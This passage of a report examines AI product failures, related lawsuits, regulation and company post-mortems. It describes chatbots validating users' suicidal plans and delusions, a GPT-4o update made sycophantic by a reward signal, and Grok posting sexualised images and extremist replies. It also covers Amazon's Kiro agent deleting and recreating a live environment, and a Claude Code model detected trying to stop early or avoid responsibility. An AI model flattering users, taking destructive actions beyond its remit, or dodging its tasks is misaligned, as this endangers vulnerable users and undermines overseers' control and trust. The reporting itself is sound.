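Starbuck's case against Google has not settled whether a disclaimer protects the company. Google relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which Walters, a radio host, sued after ChatGPT falsely connected him with embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, but only after discovery established which warnings the reader saw and how he came to receive the false answer. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. Starbuck says he warned Google in advance, which could lead to a different result.

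Six months before suing Google, Starbuck brought a similar case against Meta, whose chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he later dropped it.

Unlike the Munich publishers, Starbuck must prove what people at Google knew. If Google wins in Delaware, it may be only because nobody at the company had the required state of mind, and the answers could still have been false and harmful. In the United States, Section 230 protects websites from liability for content that others provide. In *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 does not cover text that a company's own AI generates. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion.

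### Suits over users' deaths

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August that year. A study published the same day by the research organisation RAND found a need for "further refinement" in how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about suicide (Fortune, 2025).

According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for homework and gradually came to confide in it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports allegations that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times and validated his plans. His parents call his death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices".

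OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer of 25 November 2025, it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that he had shown for several years before using it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as calling his death "a tragedy".

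Both sides' numbers could be correct. A chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between, and a monitoring system can flag hundreds of messages without triggering any action. The important question is what OpenAI should have done after a flag, when it could, for example, have ended the conversation or had a trained person look at it. The chat history should show what ChatGPT wrote, and discovery could show what the company's systems did with the flags.

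If the allegations are true, this was a quality-control failure, because OpenAI's own rules prohibited encouraging self-harm. The vanishing crisis message in the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health gives some independent reason to take the allegations seriously, but that test was of a later product and cannot show what happened in Adam's conversations.

Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is harder than proving what it wrote, because even a complete transcript cannot show what the person would have done without it. The World Health Organization estimates roughly nine suicides a year per 100,000 people worldwide. At that rate, there would be about 45,000 suicides a year among 500 million people even if a chatbot had no effect on them. Several dozen lawsuits therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the overall risk of suicide, though a court can still decide that it contributed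 to a particular death.

Other families brought similar claims. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion describing eight suits, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The alleged behavior is an especially dangerous form of sycophancy, but the experiments on flattering chatbots did not study people in a mental health crisis.

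On 30 January 2026, a judge ordered the California cases coordinated so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases, while other accounts give 12. Adam's father opposed coordination. The San Francisco Superior Court's order (2026) put the cases on hold until a trial judge took over.

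By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The new judge, Ethan Schulman, then approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Microsoft is also a defendant. The litigation could last for years.

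In one pair of cases, the victim was not the person using the chatbot. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges in federal court that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. The executor of his mother's estate sued separately in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

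In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI because the state litigation would not resolve all of the suit's claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

Another woman, who says that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her, did get a court order quickly. She alleges that he used ChatGPT to harass her and would return to it after his release from a mental health facility. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April 2026 a San Francisco judge told OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until a hearing on 6 May. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order kept that suspension in place and did not determine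 whether the company had acted too late.

### Grok's sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people so they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were children.

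Grok's images were public, so there is little doubt about what it produced, and outsiders could estimate the scale, which is rarely possible with private chats. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's company had previously sued, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about three million of the full set were sexualised and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The New York Times used a narrower definition and a nine-day period, and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

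The estimate for children corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about 20% in either direction. Judging age from a picture adds uncertainty. The campaign group did not examine the users' prompts, so an unknown number of its three million images show invented people or the users themselves. Even if only one in a hundred showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 30,000 images.

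This misuse was foreseeable because "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs, had existed for years. On 9 January, X restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers. A few days later, it announced measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

On 12 January 2026, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act into whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected people in Britain from it. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks before they introduce features such as Grok. Both investigations directly address quality control. When they opened their cases, neither regulator announced a finding that X had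 broken the law, and the published images do not show what checks X had carried out.

European lawmakers also added a ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission announced that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It is too early to tell how well regulators enforce it.

### What driverless cars have that chatbots lack

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 11 November 2026, California barred the taxis from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports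 that by the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

Waymo should fix the defects behind these failures, but the failures do not show that its cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

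A company could make the same argument for a medical chatbot, that it gives some dangerous answers but helps far more people than it harms, but at present nobody could check this. Waymo can calculate crashes per mile because it knows how far its cars have driven, and American rules require it to report crashes. A chatbot company knows how many conversations take place, but often doesn't learn whether someone followed a bad answer and fell ill. Waymo's cars can also be compared with human drivers, while a chatbot has no obvious baseline, since its users might otherwise have consulted a doctor, used a search engine or had no advice at all.

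Recalls also have the advantage of creating a public record of safety defects. Under American law, a vehicle maker that discovers a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and repair the defect for free. The agency can order a recall if the maker refuses. For Waymo, the repair is often a software update to its own fleet, so a recall need not take the cars off the road.

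No American regulator has a comparable recall power over chatbots. Apart from some state laws on serious safety incidents, a company that finds a dangerous fault in a chatbot can usually correct it without telling the public. The EU's AI Act gives national authorities a broader power to order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and a recall can consist of disabling the system. The European Commission can also require a recall of the general-purpose model on which a system is built. However, as LG München I noted in the publishers' case, the Act lets an injured party complain to a regulator but does not give that party a claim against the company.

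### The Federal Trade Commission and the EU's new liability rules

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, is the closest thing the United States has to a general regulator of chatbots. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

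A subpoena is a demand for information, so the investigation has not established any wrongdoing. It may still produce better evidence than the companies' voluntary accounts, because the companies cannot choose which incidents to discuss. The FTC's legal question is narrower than whether a chatbot is safe. A company can sell a product with many faults without deceiving anyone if it makes no false promises, but the agency could still call the practice unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

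The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon give injured people a more direct way to seek compensation. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who sues under it must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover damage to reputation, and companies cannot claim under it, so it would not have helped the Munich publishers. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant documents, and it must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant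 has shown that the defect or link is likely.

Companies still have some defences, and in most cases they can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue about a fault that a few obvious prompts reveal. Companies also remain responsible for defects they introduce through later updates, which matters for products that change as often as chatbots do.

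It is less clear whether a wrong answer makes a chatbot defective. The directive's introductory text says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive on an Austrian newspaper column that had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a skin reaction. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service and not part of the printed paper. A chatbot company could argue the same about bad medical advice. An injured user could reply that a newspaper only carries its columnist's advice, whereas a chatbot's software produces the answer, so the fault is in the product.

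## Companies' own explanations of their failures

People who sue over an AI feature may wait years to see the company's records, but companies sometimes publish a partial account of a failure in a post-mortem. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detailed post-mortems on AI products, explaining which change caused a fault, which checks the change passed and how long the repair took. Elon Musk's xAI has issued shorter statements about its chatbot Grok.

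### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI wrote that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness before the one that made it more flattering. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine them into a single model. The changes in this update included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

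An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a 25% weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.675. At 35%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.705 to 0.66. The two tie at about 29%, so a modest change in weighting can reverse which answer the training rewards. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

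OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in offline evaluations, and users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Expert testers did not name sycophancy, but some thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

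Releasing the update was a quality-control failure by OpenAI's own standards, because its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, since a company that stopped every release over a tester's vague unease would release very little. But OpenAI could have held the update for a few days and written a small test based on the testers' complaint, such as prompts in which the user is plainly wrong and wants approval.

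By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst behaviour. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty version for about five days. OpenAI gave no figures for how much more the model flattered people or how many conversations had gone badly.

OpenAI explained the incident twice. It first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May added that some testers had been uneasy and that the company had released the update anyway. Someone who read only the first explanation would blame the training and would not learn that anyone had decided to go ahead despite a warning.

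OpenAI promised to block launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

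### A reward that spread goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced a much less serious fault to a similar cause. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models started to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include the word in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%.

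The numbers did not look alarming, and OpenAI found the first link to a cause only after GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often. The link was to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered at the time, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward signal for this personality scored answers with creature words higher than other answers to the same problem.

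The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI thinks this happened because it reused some of the model's own answers as training examples, so each round of training reinforced the habit. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction in the programming tool Codex to suppress the model's mentions of goblins.

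The goblin references hurt nobody, but a reward intended for one optional setting had changed the whole product. Once someone thought to look, OpenAI could count uses of the word "goblin". A reward could also spread a habit that is harder to spot because no keyword identifies it, such as unwarranted reassurance.

### Three faults in Claude Code

In spring 2026, programmers complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three unrelated changes.

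The first was a new default setting. Claude's models write out their reasoning before they act, and an "effort" setting controls how much they write. More reasoning generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses up more of the customer's allowance. In February, Anthropic had set the default to high for its new model, Opus 4.6, and the reasoning took so long that the program seemed frozen to some users. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its tests had slightly reduced intelligence and greatly reduced waiting for most tasks. A notice in the program explained the change.

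Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April, after 34 days, Anthropic restored the higher default. One developer wrote on the forum Hacker News that they had not known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that fixing things took perhaps a day.

Anthropic's checks measured this loss of quality, and the company judged it acceptable. The average loss can be small even when the loss on the hardest tasks is large, which may be why the people doing complex engineering complained so strongly.

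The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning at every turn, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes the next turn cheaper and faster. When a user leaves a session for over an hour, the cache expires and the servers must process the whole conversation again. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, to reduce this processing.

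The program mistakenly deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. As the model lost the record of why it had done things, it became forgetful and repetitive. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the program also deleted the reasoning from the current task. The deletions made the cache useless too, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

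Anthropic did not catch the bug in human or automated code reviews, in tests of individual components or the whole program, or in everyday use by its staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days.

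Anthropic called these idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, disagreed because he had 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. He is one heavy user, but Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions affected, which would have shown whether such sessions were rare.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used the older Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the company did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which matters because engineers soon ignore a reviewer that constantly raises them.

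The third change was the instruction to be brief, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April. It limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to see what each did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

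A small drop in a model's performance is hard to detect. Suppose its true success rate on programming tasks falls from 70% to 67%. If the company tests each version on a different set of 300 tasks, a standard statistical test would detect the drop only about one time in eight. To detect it four times in five, the company would need about 3,800 tasks per version. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this number, but a small evaluation that finds no significant change is still weak evidence that nothing has changed.

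Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use exactly the same version of Claude Code as customers, and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt. Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence would get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout. The company also said it would improve its code reviewer, apply instructions written for one model only to that model, and explain product decisions in more depth on X and GitHub. It reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation.

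### Why the overlap confused everyone

From 26 March to 7 April, the lower effort setting and the caching bug were both active. A programmer who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed neither, while one who kept the default and returned to old sessions every morning would have been affected by both. If they had compared notes, the first could reasonably have suspected that the second was imagining the problems.

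The repairs were confusing too. After Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April, people with the caching bug still had bad sessions, so the repair could easily have looked like a failure. Six days after fixing the bug, the company introduced the length limit, which caused quality to fall again.

Averages also hide faults of this kind. If a bug halves the success rate in 10% of sessions, from 70% to 35%, the overall rate falls by only 3.5 percentage points, although the affected users have good reason to be angry. None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models, so anyone who tested Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong.

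### A user's own measurements

One user tried to measure the decline before Anthropic explained it. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 Claude Code session files from 30 January to 1 April. Claude wrote the analysis from the developer's logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes an audit with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo, who published it on GitHub.

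The files recorded 234,760 tool uses, such as reading or editing a file. A careful programmer reads code before changing it, so the ratio of reads to edits is a sensible rough measure of care.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
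| User interruptions per 1,000 tool uses | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis also estimated how much the model had been reasoning. Claude Code had stopped storing the reasoning text in March, but each block of reasoning still had a signature, and the signature's length had a 0.97 correlation with the length of the text. By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March. More than 90% of the decline happened before 4 March, the date of the first fault on Anthropic's list.

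Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the program had only hidden the reasoning and that the model was still producing it. He thought its absence from the stored files had probably distorted the analysis. This is a fair objection to any count of visible reasoning, but it does not apply to the estimate from the signatures. He also said that on 9 February, with Opus 4.6, Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason. This change could explain the February drop.

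A few hours later, Cherny reported on five transcripts from another user, whose effort setting had been high throughout. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, but had been right on turns where it reasoned deeply. He suspected that adaptive thinking was the cause and suggested switching it off while his team investigated. One user said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts still got poor results.

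Anthropic's post-mortem of 23 April does not list adaptive thinking as a cause. The company may have investigated it and ruled it out, but published no such finding, and outsiders cannot tell whether its list of three faults is complete.

The user's analysis has serious weaknesses of its own. All the data come from one developer's projects, and the good period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the period from 8 March. In early March, the developer went from running one to three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, on more projects. Different work could have changed the ratio of reads to edits without any change in the model. The analysis also counts 173 cases after 8 March in which a script detected the model trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, and none before. But the developer wrote the script in response to this behaviour, so the lack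 of earlier detections is weak evidence that the behaviour was new.

InfoQ concluded that the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's three causes. The dates do not support this well, because the session files end on 1 April, less than a week after the caching bug appeared and two weeks before the length limit. The files are better evidence of a change in February than of Anthropic's explanation.

Other outside figures are no stronger as evidence. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The article does not explain how the team combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks into one number. It also cites tests by Veracode, which show hardly any decline. Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability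 in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

### Anthropic's bugs of summer 2025

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had published a post-mortem on three other overlapping faults, these in the systems that run its models. Some requests went to the wrong servers, a configuration error corrupted some of the output, and a hidden bug in a compiler (software that translates programs for a particular chip) interfered with how the model chose its next word. The symptoms differed across the three kinds of chip on which Anthropic runs Claude.

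On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the routing fault, which lasted from 5 August to 4 September, had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company's post-mortem a week later put the share at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Both statements can be true because the fault grew much worse towards the end, but only the post-mortem showed customers how bad it got.

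Internal checks did not catch the problems right away, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that many users had complained by then. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality tests at more points in its systems, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising users' privacy. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company seemed to have no ordinary automated test for the compiler bug and was relying on more evaluations instead. His objection is reasonable, because evaluating the model's answers detects such a bug only indirectly and with much noise, while a test of the faulty calculation would give a clear pass or fail.

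### Grok's two bad prompts

xAI's explanations of Grok's failures are much shorter. On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on X that had nothing to do with the subject. One of the people who received such a reply had asked about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, as quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

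The employee had bypassed xAI's code review, so the change was never checked. According to the article *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, xAI promised extra checks in the review process, measures to stop staff from changing the prompt without approval, constant monitoring, and publication of the system prompt on GitHub. In February, an engineer had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. X users had also discovered that instruction.

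xAI did not name the employee or publish the altered text. Nor did it disclose what happened to those responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. Grok told users that its prompt had ordered it to accept the genocide story as real, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions can be a fabrication. When Grok later expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, xAI blamed the same unauthorised change. Without the text, outsiders cannot judge whether that is plausible.

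At about 11 p.m. on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that fed into its chatbot, Grok, and the update restored old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

xAI published more this time. Its staff had tested the instructions by ablation and identified three lines as the cause, which are quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. Together they made Grok imitate extremist posts when it should have refused or disagreed. None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so a reviewer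 could have read them without expecting this result, but a tester who had Grok reply to a few hateful posts would probably have seen it.

xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new prompt. It did not explain why abandoned instructions were still in a place from which an update could revive them, or what tests the update had gone through. The company says it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for some hours after that, and xAI has not explained the delay.

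### Whether the incidents share a pattern

The table shows how closely each incident fits a pattern in which a small change passes every test and users are the first to notice the damage. It uses the companies' own accounts where they gave them.

| Incident | Change | What the checks showed | Who noticed first | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | New reward signal and other training changes | Good scores, but some testers uneasy | Testers, vaguely, before release | About 5 days |
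| Claude faults, 2025 | Routing, configuration and compiler faults | No early alarm | Users | Up to 30 days |
| Claude Code effort | Lower default setting | A small loss, which Anthropic accepted | Anthropic, before release | 34 days |
| Claude Code caching | Bug in a cost-saving update | Passed | Users | 15 days |
| Claude Code length limit | Two lines in the system prompt | Passed | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4 days |
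| Goblins | Reward for one personality | No alarm | Users and a safety researcher | At least 4 months |
| Grok, May 2025 | Edited prompt | Employee avoided review | Users | Some hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Update that revived old instructions | Not disclosed | xAI, by its own account, after Grok had posted publicly | 16 hours |

The full explanation fits only three of the eight cases: the 2025 Claude faults, the caching bug and the goblins. In two others, the GPT-4o update and the lower effort setting, the company had a warning before release and went ahead anyway. Better tests alone would not have prevented those two, because someone also had to act on the results. Grok's failure in May was an access problem, and the obvious remedy is to prevent any single employee from changing a live product alone.

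Most of the changes were small in the sense that an engineer could describe each in a sentence. The length limit, for example, took two lines of text to write. Companies tend to match testing to the size of a change, which works well enough for ordinary software but badly for a model, where a short instruction can affect every answer.

Like press reports, post-mortems overrepresent faults that users noticed, because a company has little reason to explain a fault in public unless customers are already complaining about it. Judging how well the checks work would require knowing how many faulty updates each one stopped, and none of these post-mortems gives that number.

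### What the companies can leave out

Companies publish no post-mortem for most incidents. On 21 September 2026, several Claude models returned errors for 80 minutes. Anthropic reported in its log entry, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), that it had identified the cause, but did not state what it was. An outage is visible to everyone, but a company that finds a subtle loss of quality can fix it without publishing a log entry.

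Companies also decide how to describe their motives. Many users suspected that Anthropic had reduced Claude Code's reasoning because it was short of computing power. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its systems and that computing power was "a constraint across the entire industry", but said that the faults had specific technical causes and that it never degrades its models on purpose. These claims can both be true, since two of the three changes were meant to reduce waiting or the cost of processing, and a company with plenty of spare capacity would have felt less pressure to make them. A post-mortem can identify the faulty code, but it is poor evidence of why the company wanted the change.

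Companies' first explanations of a failure deserve particular caution. Nolan reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong with Claude Code and that users were largely to blame, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Musk first said the July failure happened because Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put much of the responsibility on users. Two days later, his company blamed its own instructions to Grok.

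Outsiders have been able to properly test one company's account, OpenAI's explanation of problems with its programming tool, Codex. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex had deteriorated. OpenAI found nothing wrong in its usage and main metrics, but it had a team investigate for a week, moved all its staff to the same setup as customers, and examined more than 100 reports a day. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported several small faults and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, the tool lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised long conversations, and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions could make it switch languages mid-sentence.

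In January 2026, an outside developer found a problem the team had missed. Since 1 October, Codex had been silently deleting settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries, which made some users' calculations fall back on much slower methods. In the developer's test, described in johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.7. OpenAI merged a fix the day after the report and thanked the developer in its release notes.

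This does not overturn OpenAI's conclusion, because the fault affected only people with certain setups, slowed their programs without making the model less capable, and appeared after the first complaints. But it had been live for a month when OpenAI published its findings, and it stayed live for another ten weeks. The developer could trace it because the code for this part of Codex and its history are public. Outsiders have no such access to the reward signals behind GPT-4o or the evaluations that Claude Code passed.

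## Internal documents and staff accounts of release pressure

Companies rarely publish how long they allowed for testing or whose objections they overruled, even in post-mortems. Leaked documents and interviews with staff at Amazon, OpenAI, Meta and Google contain some of this information. They point to four separate causes of faulty AI products: deadlines set to keep up with rivals, success measured by how much people used a product, testers who could not stop a launch, and risks that no one was clearly responsible for. More testing time would directly help only with the first, although critics often blame the faults on companies testing too little as they race their rivals.

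### The agent that deleted an environment

In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, a tool that tracks their spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the tool ran. Kiro could carry out the deletion itself because coding agents can run commands as well as write code.

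Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the engineer did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, also quotes a senior AWS employee who knew of at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

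Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, "not AI". Someone had misconfigured a role (the set of permissions attached to an account), which let the engineer do more than Amazon intended. The company argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same interruption. It added that only one service in one of its 39 regions had failed, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, unless the user changes that setting.

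The two accounts agree on most of the facts: an AI tool was involved, the engineer had too much access, and nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon is right that a person with that access could have deleted the environment, but a person would probably have hesitated to delete a live system to repair it. An ordinary script does only what somebody wrote in it, whereas an agent picks its own way of finishing a task, so permissions that are tolerable for a careful engineer may be dangerous for an agent. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, which serve customers.

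The accounts conflict over a second outage, which several employees said involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the Financial Times that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the incident affected a system outside AWS.

Neither side mentioned a deadline. The December interruption is good evidence that Amazon lacked a control on a new kind of tool, which it had launched five months earlier, but weak evidence that it rushed the release.

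### Amazon's retail outages

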